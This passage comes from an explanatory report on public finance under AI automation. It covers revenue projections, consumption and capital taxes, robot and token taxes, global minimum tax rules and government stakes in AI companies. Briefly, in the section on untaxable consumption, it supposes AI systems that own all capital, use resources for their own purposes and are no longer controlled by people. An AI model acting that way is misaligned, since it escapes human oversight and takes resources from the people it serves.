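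| Capital takes the gains | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49 points lower | 126 |
| The same, but labour shares the gains | 1 point | 6% | Owners and workers in the richest fifth | 94 points lower | 81 |

Rising inequality reduces the debt because the income tax is progressive. Households in the richest fifth pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6% for all households.

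Economic growth is the same in the last two rows, with GDP 35% higher after 30 years than it would otherwise be. The debt differs by 45 percentage points of GDP because the economists assume that the extra capital income is taxed at 15% instead of 25.9%.

The economists calculated the 15% from the tax rates on two kinds of capital income. A new investment that earns only the normal return is taxed at about 6% if it is equipment and 21% if it is a commercial building, or roughly 10% on average. Income from existing assets and from unusually high profits is taxed at 28%, because the company pays 21% and its shareholders pay an effective 9% on what is left (1 − 0.79 × 0.91). If half the new capital income is taxed at 10% and half at 28%, the average is 19%, which the economists reduced to 15% to allow for evasion.

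Debt falls most in the capital-heavy scenario because its productivity gain is twice that of the others. The shift of income from labour to capital cancels about half of the improvement in the debt that the extra growth would bring. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* gets the cause wrong in describing the results as showing that debt falls most when income shifts to capital, but it is right that the light taxation of capital income greatly affects the outcome.

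These results are evidence against a simple collapse in revenue, because even lightly taxed profits add to revenue when the economy grows. Suppose output is 100 units, workers earn 60, and the federal government collects 17. Output then grows by 35 units. The table below applies Dynan and colleagues' tax rates, 15% on new profits and 20.6% on wages.

| | Revenue | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | 17 | 17% |
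| All 35 new units go to capital | 22.3 | 16.5% |
| Half of existing wages also become profit | 20.6 | 15.2% |
| The same, but the government can't tax the new profits | 10.8 | 8% |

In the second row, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 44%, but revenue rises by almost a third. Revenue is higher than at the start even if half of all existing wages turn into profit. Revenue falls sharply only if the new profits go untaxed.

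Profits could go untaxed without anyone breaking the law or moving abroad. American companies can deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it. A company that earns $10 billion and spends $9 billion on robots therefore reports about $1 billion of taxable profit. In an economy like the one Binder describes, where owners reinvest most of what they earn, corporate tax might raise little while the boom lasted.

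Dynan and colleagues do not model such a boom. Their largest gain, 35% over 30 years, is smaller than the gain Binder's economy would make in its fastest year. They also leave out the existing wages that become profit when capital replaces workers. They suggest that this effect might be small because those workers could be low-paid and pay little income tax, but this would not be true if AI replaced lawyers and programmers. They do not count profits that move abroad either. Some of the cases they omit are milder, such as one in which AI raises the productivity of less educated workers most.

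Most of the improvement in the debt comes from lower spending relative to GDP. In the scenario with shared gains, lower spending contributes 30 of the 39 points, and higher revenue relative to GDP contributes only 2. Pensions already being paid rise with prices rather than wages, and many programmes, including defence, grow more slowly than the economy in the projection. But Congress has kept most spending outside pensions and health care roughly stable as a share of GDP for decades, so Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly "illusory".

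### Whether the tax base will hold

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, considers the worry overstated. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* replies to OpenAI's proposals for modernising the tax system and to Brookings' *Future tax policy*, the Korinek and Lockwood article discussed earlier. ITIF argues that displaced workers will move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of technology. Labour's share of US income mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, through the spread of computers and the internet.

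ITIF also calculated how far labour's share would have to fall before federal revenue dropped below its starting level of about $4.7 trillion. The share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year, or to roughly 21% after ten years. The ten-year figure is lower because economic growth raises revenue each year.

Some flaws in ITIF's calculation make the loss of revenue look too small, and others make it look too large. Its figures imply growth of about 4.5% a year, which must include inflation. With growth of 2% after inflation, revenue would lose purchasing power once labour's share fell below 39% in the tenth year. ITIF also leaves out tax on income that moves from wages to profits. Its 17% tax rate on labour is too low to match Korinek and Lockwood's estimate that labour supplies three quarters of federal revenue, which implies a rate of about 22%. With 2% growth, a 22% tax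 on labour and Dynan and colleagues' 15% tax on profits, labour's share could fall to about 13% before revenue bought less than it does today.

ITIF's claim that revenue would probably keep growing is therefore stronger than its calculation suggests, as long as the government can tax the profits. But in that last example, revenue would have fallen from 17% of GDP to 14%. Pensions for new retirees rise with wages, and health spending has usually grown faster than GDP, so a government can collect more money every year and still be unable to pay for what it has promised.

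The historical argument is weaker. Displaced workers found new jobs in the past because there was other work that machines couldn't do. Their experience is poor evidence about AI and robots that could do the new jobs too, though it is good evidence about AI that automates only some tasks. ITIF calls a fall in labour's share to 21% within ten years borderline implausible, but does not discuss full automation.

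The Tax Foundation, another Washington research group, also advises against designing tax policy around the full replacement of human labour, because there is so far no evidence of disruption on that scale. It favours reforms that would make sense whatever effect AI has.

Ieong and colleagues reach a much gloomier result than ITIF. They simulated an average OECD country under six scenarios. Total revenue over ten years was roughly flat under the most favourable assumptions and 15% lower under the least favourable. Modest support for displaced workers raised the worst loss to 28%. They present these figures as a test of what could go wrong, not as predictions.

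Both sides could be right about different countries. ITIF considers only the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based and pay tax. The average OECD country has few such companies, and if its firms replace staff with American software, some of the lost wages become American profits. A country that relies heavily on labour taxes and imports its AI could lose revenue while the United States gains it.

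Competition between AI companies could also make profits hard to tax. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes two ways of pricing AI. If a few monopolists own the systems, most of the wages that AI replaces become profit, and the government would have to roughly double corporate tax rates to tax that income as heavily as wages. If competition forces companies to sell AI at cost, other firms cut their prices too, and little profit may be left to tax.

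Falling prices would reduce what the government paid for many goods, but not its debts, which are fixed in dollars.

### Official estimates

Official forecasters have published little about AI's effect on revenue, and none of the estimates below covers full automation. The OBR's report of July 2026 goes furthest. Its main projection keeps wages at 40% of British GDP and taxes at about 38%. In an alternative scenario, AI halves the wage share to 20% by 2075–76, and taxes fall to just under 35% of GDP. By the same arithmetic as in the insurance example, moving 20% of GDP from wages to profits reduces tax revenue by 20 × 0.19, or 3.8% of GDP.

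Losing revenue worth nearly 4% of GDP would be serious, but not a collapse. The OBR separately expects an ageing population, health costs and other pressures to raise spending from 40% of GDP in 2030–31 to 49% in 2075–76. Lower revenue from wages would widen the resulting budget gap by almost half.

The OBR's scenario is pessimistic about growth because it assumes that AI halves the wage share without enlarging the economy. If GDP were about 11% larger, the lower tax share would bring in as much money as before. The OBR's central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, with alternatives ranging from less than 0.1 to 0.8. If those gains continued for the scenario's 45 years, 0.2 points a year would add 9% to GDP and 0.8 points would add 43%.

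The scenario's treatment of profits is more optimistic, since it assumes that existing taxes would apply to all of them. The OBR lists gains that move offshore as a separate risk. It also notes that labour's share of British income has been stable since the mid-1980s, and that halving that share is at the upper end of what researchers have considered.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* describes the direction, size and timing of the effect on revenue as uncertain. In the CBO's budget projections, AI adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to business productivity growth over the next decade.

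*AI meets trade*, an OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person, depending on the country, or between 1% and 10% over ten years. The paper gives no figure for tax revenue, but the wide range suggests that some governments will have much less growth to tax than others.

In December 2025, the IMF held a planning exercise in which economists and AI experts considered two scenarios for the next five years. In one, companies adopted AI unevenly, and in the other, AI spread rapidly and many job losses came early. In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) report that both scenarios could reduce labour tax revenue while raising the need for social spending. They do not estimate how much revenue governments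 would lose.

### Revenue may fall before growth arrives

Employers usually send the government tax with every payroll, so mass layoffs reduce revenue within weeks. Taxes on the resulting profits can take much longer to arrive. Shareholders pay capital gains tax only when they sell, and under US law nobody pays income tax on the gain on an asset that its owner holds until death.

The revenue from faster growth also takes years to build up. A lasting increase of one percentage point in US productivity growth would raise federal revenue by $143 billion in 2028 and $834 billion in 2036, according to Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine. Even the 2036 figure is only about a fifth of the deficit that Reason expects under current policies.

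Suppose automation eliminates 5% of wages in one year, equal to 3% of GDP, and adds one percentage point to growth every year after that. If wages are taxed at 20.6%, the government immediately loses about 0.6% of GDP in revenue. Taxing the extra output at 15% adds another 0.15% of GDP to revenue each year. Revenue takes about four years to recover if companies pay no tax on the wages they save. If they pay 15% on those savings immediately, recovery takes just over one year.

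Price and Suresh modelled a larger shock, in which AI displaces 10% of the workforce. They found that the loss of revenue would be comparable to that in a recession, even if the displaced workers found new jobs with similar pay. The loss would be greater if AI replaced highly paid office workers, who pay a disproportionate share of income tax.

The Yale Budget Lab's estimates for 2030 are more encouraging. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) quotes its finding that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3%. The gain would be about twice as large if labour's share of income did not fall. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that slower AI growth would hardly change revenue in 2030. Even a gain of $216 billion would be only about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that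 the CBO expects that year.

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) found a similar pattern over ten years. An exceptionally strong productivity boom could reduce the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. But AI might also shift income to lightly taxed capital, put more people on income support, lengthen retirements by helping people live longer, raise interest rates and start an arms race. Together, these effects could offset more than half of the improvement.

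Interest rates could rise before AI produces any extra growth because, as Barhoumi and colleagues explain, investors who expect an AI boom may demand higher returns straight away. With US federal debt at about 101% of GDP, each additional percentage point of interest would eventually cost the government about 1% of GDP a year, more than it loses in the example of vanished wages. Barhoumi and colleagues see little sign in current interest rates that investors expect such a boom soon.

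Share prices could also rise early, and governments would collect some capital gains tax from investors who sold. That revenue could help cover the gap, but it would disappear if the boom turned out to be a bubble.

A government with low debt could borrow for a few years until growth caught up. Ieong and colleagues warn that a government might be left with inflation, controls on moving money abroad, deep spending cuts or default if it was already heavily indebted, imported most of its AI and waited for proof of mass unemployment before acting.

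## What states could tax or own instead of wages

A government that loses its wage taxes can tax what people buy, what owners earn or the machines themselves, or it can own some of the machines. Korinek and Lockwood argue that the best choice depends on who uses the economy's output. While people still consume most of what machines produce, taxes on consumption can replace taxes on wages. Once owners or AI systems reinvest nearly everything, so little is consumed that the government has to tax capital directly.

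### Taxing what people buy

A constant tax on consumption has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. Suppose a woman has £50,000 in savings and will earn another £100,000 in her life. Ignoring interest, a 25% consumption tax means her £150,000 buys goods worth £120,000 before tax. If the government instead takes 20% of both her wages and her savings, she has £120,000 left and can buy the same goods. In general, a consumption tax at rate *t* matches a tax of *t*/(1 + *t*) on wages and existing wealth.

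A 25% consumption tax and a 20% wage tax are still equivalent if the worker saves. If she earns £100 and invests it for a year at 10%, the consumption tax leaves her with goods worth 110 ÷ 1.25, or £88. The wage tax leaves her £80 to invest, which also grows to £88. But if the government taxed her investment income at 20% as well as her wages, she would end up with £86.40, so she would have less reason to save. This is why Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes to taxes on ordinary investment income. In their model, replacing such taxes with consumption taxes can make some people better off and nobody worse off, if everyone can borrow freely and has similar tastes.

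The equivalence becomes more important as wages shrink. A shareholder without a job pays no wage tax, but he pays a consumption tax whenever he spends his fortune. Pensioners pay it too, even though they already paid income tax on the wages they saved. An unexpected rise in the tax is in effect a levy on everyone's savings, but announcing it years ahead would encourage people to spend early.

Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5% to replace all its taxes, compared with 31% for a flat tax on personal income. The highest standard VAT rate in the EU is Hungary's, at 27%. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, expects the change to be less disruptive. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and the US income tax works much like a consumption tax for most households because it exempts many forms of saving.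 If output grew enormously, fairly low rates could pay for the services governments provide today.

High consumption taxes push people towards things the government cannot tax. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of a household that washes dishes by hand because a tax has made dishwashers expensive. At present, governments keep taxes low enough to avoid discouraging work, so these distortions stay fairly small. If hardly anyone worked, tax evasion and untaxed housework would become the main limits on tax rates. Governments might then set higher rates on goods used in time-consuming activities at home. Weinzierl doubts that the benefit would justify the complexity of varying the rates.

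In one model of an economy without wages, the best policy is an almost unlimited consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally. Everyone could then buy nearly the same amount, and the tax would discourage neither work nor saving. In practice, black markets would emerge long before the tax got that high. If governments could not raise the consumption tax any further, a tax on capital income would become worthwhile even though it would slow growth.

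### When people consume little of the output

Consumption is now about two thirds of US GDP. If it fell to a third, a consumption tax would need a rate of 75% to raise a quarter of GDP, and if it fell to a tenth, the rate would have to be 250%. Billionaires facing such rates could spend their money in another country.

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption to shrink this far only if a few owners already have everything they want and reinvest the rest, or if AI systems accumulate resources for their own purposes. They compare the resulting stock of capital to a growing tree, and ask how much of it people should harvest each year. In the model, the AI systems own all capital and use some output in ways the government cannot tax. The government takes a fraction *t* of what remains, people consume it, and the rest becomes next year's capital:

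next year's capital = (1 − *t*) × *G* × this year's capital

*G* is the growth factor without the tax, so a *G* of 1.2 means growth of 20% a year.

A larger harvest gives people more now but less later. The human discount factor, β, measures how much people value satisfaction a year from now compared with the same satisfaction today, and economists commonly put it at about 0.96. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to satisfaction, the part of total satisfaction that depends on the tax is

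log(*t*)/(1 − β) + β × log(1 − *t*)/(1 − β)²

The first term is the gain from a larger share each year, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The sum is largest when *t* = 1 − β, or 4% a year.

This 4% applies to the whole stock of capital, so it is a much heavier tax than 4% of profits. If capital grows from 100 to 120 in a year, the government takes 4.8, which is 24% of the gain.

The best rate does not depend on *G* in this version because two effects cancel out. Faster growth increases the reward for waiting, but it also makes people richer later, when they need the extra consumption less. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than this version assumes as people get richer, the second effect is stronger and people should take more now. With a standard elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between consumption now and later, the best rate is 1 − √(β/*G*), or about 11% when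 capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year.

The table shows what people would receive each year from an initial capital of 100.

| Tax rate | First year | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.8 | 20 | 81 | 335 |
| 11% | 12.7 | 26 | 52 | 106 |

The lower rate leaves people with less for about 14 years and far more after that. The choice of formula matters even more if growth is faster. If capital doubled every year, roughly the pace Binder calculates, the first formula would still give 4%, but the second would give 31%.

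Weinzierl questions whether taxing AI would mean much if people no longer controlled it, since it is unclear why the AI would let them. If people did control it, he thinks taxing capital would be fairly easy. Most governments already tax dividends and profits, and slightly slower growth would hardly matter amid such abundance. The harvesting model is therefore most useful for a world in which people still make the rules but a few owners reinvest nearly everything. It can also help a government or charity that owns an AI system decide how much of the proceeds to spend.

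### Rents and the normal return

Taxes on capital differ greatly in how much they discourage investment. The *normal return* is the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, so taxing it deters some investments. *Economic rent* is income beyond what is needed to get someone to do the activity that earns it, such as monopoly profit or the income from bare land. A government can tax away most of this rent without changing what anyone does.

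| What the government taxes | Whom the tax deters | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic rent | Nobody, if officials identify the rent correctly | Disguising rent as ordinary profit, or moving patents and software abroad |
| The normal return | Savers and investors | Investing abroad, or delaying the sale of assets |
| Robots | Firms that would use robots productively | Relabelling machines, or making the goods abroad |
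| Computing hardware or its use | AI developers and builders of data centres | Building abroad, or writing software that needs fewer calculations |
| AI output sold to consumers | People who use AI services | Underreporting sales, or running a free model at home |

A cash-flow tax is one way to tax only rent. The company deducts its whole investment at once, and the government refunds the tax on any loss. Suppose the rate is 50% and a company invests $100. The government refunds $50 and, like a silent partner, later takes half of whatever the investment pays back. If the normal return is 5% and the investment pays back $105, the government receives $52.50 on its $50, which is just the normal return. It gets more than that only if the investment earns more than 5%.

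Norway taxes oil profits at a marginal rate of 78%, and companies still drill there. But an oil field can't move, while an AI company can transfer ownership of its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country.

High profits may also be a reward for risk, which makes rent difficult to identify. Suppose ten companies each invest $10 billion in AI, nine lose everything and the tenth gets back $110 billion. The winner has made eleven times its investment, but the ten together have made a return of only 10%. A government that took most of the winner's profit without refunding the losers would deter the next ten companies from trying.

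Land and minerals are much easier to tax because they can't be moved abroad and a tax doesn't reduce their supply. But Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the income from them, which is about 5% of world income. The average OECD government collects about seven times that share of its country's income. Korinek and Lockwood list newer sources of rent that could grow with AI, including radio spectrum, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can copy. AI monopolies could earn rent too, but competition might force them to pass it on to customers before governments could tax it.

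Existing corporate taxes mostly spare the normal return, because companies can deduct depreciation and interest. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that corporate tax could become the basis for a harvesting tax, since it already applies to legal entities that aren't people. To do that, governments would have to remove deductions they introduced to encourage investment.

### Robots and computing hardware

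A robot tax charges a company for owning or operating robots. Its supporters argue that taxing wages more heavily than machines gives companies an incentive to replace workers even when the machines are no better. In Germany, for example, taxes and social security contributions make up nearly half the cost of employing a single worker on the average wage, while companies pay about 30% on their profits.

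The annual tax needed to replace lost wage revenue could exceed the price of the robot. A robot that does the work of four Americans, each earning $30 an hour, replaces about $250,000 a year in wages. Taxed at 22%, those wages brought in about $55,000 a year, while Binder's robot costs $30,000. A company would still gain by buying the first robots, because even with the tax they would be much cheaper than the workers. But a foreign competitor with untaxed robots could soon undercut it.

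A robot is also hard to define. A law would have to specify whether it covered self-driving lorries, automatic warehouses and dishwashers. Some proposals would instead charge companies that lay off workers because of automation, but a new company that never hired anyone would pay nothing.

Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid taxing robots and computing hardware while people are still the main consumers, because such taxes discourage useful investment. They make an exception for taxes that steer inventors towards machines that help workers instead of replacing them, but the reason for that exception disappears once labour has lost most of its value.

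Computing hardware is easier to count than robots because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. A government could tax the chips or the number of calculations they perform, but either tax would encourage developers to build abroad. Korinek and Lockwood discuss monopoly profits from selling chips separately. A tax on those profits would fall on economic rent, so it should do less harm than a tax on everyone who uses the chips.

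### The case for a token tax

AI companies usually bill for their models by the *token*, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should work out how governments could tax tokens at the point of sale. Under a 10% tax, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed. A country without AI companies could tax the tokens its residents used, even if the data centre was abroad.

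The three researchers want cloud computing firms to keep independent records of token use. If the AI company's figures looked wrong, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. The researchers acknowledge that the first two methods still have unsolved technical problems, so for now the tax would depend on inspections, which companies would resist to protect their secrets.

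An AI company could cheat by underreporting tokens, hiding the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers, or secretly substituting a cheaper model. A business could escape the system by running a freely available model on its own chips. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to catch such businesses.

They also consider the objections that the tax would drive innovative companies away and that cheap AI would spread further and benefit everyone. They reply to both that governments could exempt small companies and wait to impose the tax until AI profits were very large. They accept that an audit system would be expensive, but expect it to cost much less than the lost wage taxes.

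Another objection is that the United States or China could punish any country that imposed the tax. The United States has threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, and Canada dropped its own digital tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries, such as the EU, could resist this pressure better than one country alone.

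They prefer taxing tokens to taxing calculations because a more efficient model needs fewer calculations to write the same computer program. If the number of calculations halved, a tax on them would raise half as much, while the number of tokens would not change. But this advantage requires a fixed charge per token. They propose a percentage of the price, so revenue would fall whenever AI companies cut their prices.

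A percentage tax would also make most technical auditing unnecessary, because tax officials could check the company's bills as they do for any other sales tax. Token counts would matter mainly when a company gave its AI away or bundled it with other products.

The largest weakness of the token tax is that it would exempt AI used by businesses. The exemption follows sound tax theory, because taxing what businesses buy distorts how they produce. But an insurer that replaced its claims handlers with software would pay no token tax, even though the government would lose the taxes on their wages. The token tax would therefore be close to a VAT on AI subscriptions, which most countries with a VAT already charge. At a rate of 10%, it would replace a tenth of what the US federal government collects from labour only if consumers spent nearly $4 trillion a year on AI.

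### Capital that can leave

Companies can move capital more easily than most people can move house, so countries compete for it with low taxes. Trammell and Patel expect automation to intensify this competition. Owners can leave existing machines where they are and build the next ones elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. If he earns 5% a year and invests all his earnings in the other country, he will have twice as much capital there as in the country that raised taxes after about a decade. At 100% a year, this takes less than a year.

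Companies today also need skilled workers near their factories, which limits where they can move. Robot factories could operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space. A tax haven that attracted enough of them might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

When growth is fast, taxing capital also leaves a country further behind a military rival. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, an economy that gave up 4% of its capital each year would have less than half as much capital as an untaxed rival after 20 years. At 11% a year, it would have about a ninth as much.

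Governments have tried to limit tax competition with a global minimum tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. If a company pays only 5% in one country, that country can collect the other 10%. If it does not, the country where the company has its headquarters can collect the difference, and if that country does not, other countries where the company operates can. Dozens of countries, including Britain, Japan and most EU members, have made these rules law.

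The United States did not adopt the global minimum tax rules. In January 2026, the countries in the agreement accepted a "side-by-side" system that lets American-headquartered groups opt out of the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned outside those countries. These groups still owe any top-up that a country charges on profits earned within its borders. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, at roughly 13–14%, but that tax lets a company average its taxes across countries, so profits in a tax haven can escape further tax if the company pays enough elsewhere. Since many of the leading AI companies are American, this leaves a large gap in the global minimum.

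The rules also favour automated factories. A company can exempt some profit from the top-up tax, equal to a percentage of its payroll, buildings and equipment in a country. This percentage will be 5% by 2033. If a company owned €10 billion of robots in a country without corporate tax and earned €1 billion there, it could then exempt €500 million, and the top-up tax would be only 7.5% of its profit.

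Even owners who don't move away are difficult to tax when their companies are private. Public companies' shares have a daily market price, but a private company's shares may last have been sold many months ago. The founder may also lack the cash to pay a tax on unsold shares. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that California's billionaires paid income tax equal to about 0.2% of their wealth a year from 2023 to 2025. They also cite a researcher who thinks existing taxes reach about 60% of the economic income of the richest 0.1% of Americans. He would raise current rates and tax the gains on inherited assets instead of introducing a wealth tax, which might be unconstitutional at the federal level.

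Any of these taxes could become harder to pass if the owners of AI gain political influence. Dynan and colleagues warn that if a government waited for proof that AI profits were going to a few owners, those owners might already be powerful enough to block a tax. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that billionaires should support a well-designed progressive tax because otherwise they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

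### Should the whole world tax capital?

Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital with higher rates for larger fortunes. They accept that it would slow growth more than a capital tax does today, because saving would determine how fast an automated economy grew. They still prefer it to a consumption tax, because rich people might postpone their spending until a friendlier government cut the rate. A consumption tax would also leave them in control of the machines, even if it limited what they could spend on themselves.

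They would tax large inheritances most heavily. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had kept in case they lived longer, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving by less than taxing people while they are alive. They also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as US law requires of charitable foundations.

Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying for a tax on capital. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% a year after tax and machines lose 10% of their value each year. A machine then has to earn 14% of its price a year. If the government takes half of what is left after depreciation, the machine has to earn 18%, so investors build fewer machines until the remaining ones earn that much.

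With the standard production function and a capital share of one third, the capital stock would shrink by 31% and wages by 12%. In an economy that produced 100 units before the tax, workers would lose 7.9 units and the government would collect only 6.5, so workers would be worse off even if they received all of the revenue. A worldwide tax would not prevent this, because savers with nowhere to move their money could still spend it instead of saving it.

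This is a strong argument against taxing the normal return while most people live on wages. It weakens as wages disappear, because workers then have little income from wages to lose. It also assumes that investors earn barely enough to keep saving. If investments returned 50% a year during a boom, a tax that took half the return would still leave investors with 25%, so they would probably keep investing, though with less money. Albrecht's objection does not apply to taxes on land and other fixed resources, and he acknowledges that a government could still tax those or consumption. But none of these taxes would give ordinary people control over the machines.

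### Owning part of the machines

A government that takes payment in shares avoids several of these problems. It does not need to value a private company, because it can take 5% of the shares whatever they are worth, and the founder does not need to find any cash. Reinvestment does not reduce the government's claim either. A company that spends most of its earnings on robots may have little profit left to tax, but the government's 5% stake includes a share of the robots' value.

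Dynan and colleagues add that companies work hard to reduce their taxes so that they can pay their shareholders more. A government that owns shares benefits from this effort. Its shares are also harder to take away than tax revenue, because a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax. Korinek and Lockwood see public ownership as insurance, because the shares would gain the most if wage taxes failed.

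Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, is the best-known example of large-scale public ownership. It received its first deposit in 1996 and is now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. It owns on average about 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies. The government normally spends only the fund's expected return, about 3% a year. By law the fund invests only abroad and cannot hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares. These limits make it harder for politicians to use the fund to control Norwegian businesses.

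Federal taxes on Americans' labour raise about $3.9 trillion a year. Replacing them would take a far larger fund, roughly $130 trillion if the government spent 3% of it each year, which is well above the value of all listed US companies. A fund bought at today's prices could replace these taxes only if its shares rose enormously in value, as they might in an automated economy.

Alaska has saved part of its oil income in a state fund since the 1970s and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from it since 1982. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget deficit, cut the dividend from just over $2,000 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depended on the normal budget process, so residents had no automatic right to it. Public ownership thus gave Alaskans an income, but politicians still decided how large it was.

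A new fund would also carry risks. Dynan and colleagues note that if the government borrowed to buy shares, it would lose money if they earned less than the interest on the debt. If the fund bought only publicly traded companies, it might miss the years when AI companies grew fastest, but investing in private ones would be complicated and could bring embarrassing losses. A fund that began as a passive investor might later give in to pressure to support favoured industries.

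### Windfall clauses and a widely held company

Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profit. It might pledge 20% of all profit above 1% of world output (about $1.2 trillion a year). Even Nvidia earns only about a fifth of that threshold, so the promise costs little today and is easier to obtain. Holding a company to it is difficult once the sums are large. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it removed the cap and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26% instead.

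In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in the company that develops AGI. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could own up to perhaps 20% each. Bostrom expects this to give powerful shareholders a reason to protect the company and rival countries less reason to race against it.

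Bostrom compares the idea with an AGI project owned by the US government. Even if all Americans had equal stakes in it, the other 95.8% of humanity would have none, which gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.96. World share ownership has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90–0.92, so ownership of the company would be slightly less unequal. But the comparison is little help in judging how the poorest half of the world would fare, because they own hardly any shares and would get almost nothing directly from either project.

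Even if ownership were spread widely, a few people could keep control. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If founders held one million of the 1,000-vote shares and the public held 900 million of the one-vote shares, the founders would have most of the votes and about 0.1% of the profit. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely as well.

Bostrom relies partly on taxes to spread the profits to people without shares, but wants governments to promise not to nationalise the company or impose "confiscatory taxes" on it. Keeping that promise would limit how much a government could raise from the company if wages disappeared.

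### Government stakes in AI companies

*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 President Trump's administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, and that he planned to discuss giving Americans shares in AI companies. No legal mechanism existed for giving out these shares. A Daily Maverick column reports that Trump suggested taxpayers should be "essentially a partner" in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

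Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on certain companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, have voting rights and board seats, and pay dividends to citizens. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested a smaller version, in which leading AI companies would give 5% of their shares to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

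A 5% stake would add little to what the government already receives. Federal corporate tax takes 21% of taxable profit, and a 5% share of the remaining 79% would add about 4 percentage points. At OpenAI's reported value of $850 billion, the stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about three days of federal revenue. Sanders's plan would take half of the nearly $4 trillion at which investors value OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, or about $2 trillion, as much as Norway's fund. But at Norway's 3% rate, that would yield only about $60 billion a year, or roughly $175 for each American.

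In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may offer shares as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Taxpayers could then end up supporting companies that would otherwise fail.

A government that owns part of a company also has a financial reason to regulate it less strictly. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the same conflict. When US officials forced Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June, the company lost sales. If the government had owned half of Anthropic, it would have borne half the loss.

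Public shares also give those in office direct control over money and companies, which a tax does not. A president who appointed a fund's managers could use the fund's votes to choose a company's directors, or to decide whether the company paid dividends or built more data centres, without a new law from Congress. A government that funded itself from dividends would also need less from its taxpayers, which could affect how it treated them.

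Dynan and colleagues describe an alternative that gives politicians less control, in which each citizen receives shares in a personal account. Full ownership would let people sell the shares, but some would sell early or invest badly and might end up with neither wages nor capital. Giving them a claim on a government fund that they could not sell would better protect them from their own mistakes, but they would depend on the government to keep paying.

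## How national defence would be paid for

Defence takes a fairly small part of most governments' budgets, so it might seem easy to keep paying for after wages shrink. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, reports that the world spent $2,887 billion on armed forces in 2025, or 2.5% of world GDP, and that the average country devoted 6.9% of government spending to its military. The figures for China, Russia and Ukraine below are estimates.

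| | Military spending in 2025, $ billion | % of GDP, 2016 | % of GDP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| China | 336 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Russia | 190 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Germany | 114 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| United Kingdom | 89 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Ukraine | 84 | 3.7 | 40 |
| France | 68 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Poland | 47 | 1.9 | 4.5 |

Defence accounts for 8.3% of all government spending in the United States, 5.1% in China and nearly a fifth in Russia, according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. China's official budget leaves out some military research and other costs. The US Defense Department estimated in 2025 that China's true spending was 32–63% above the official figure.

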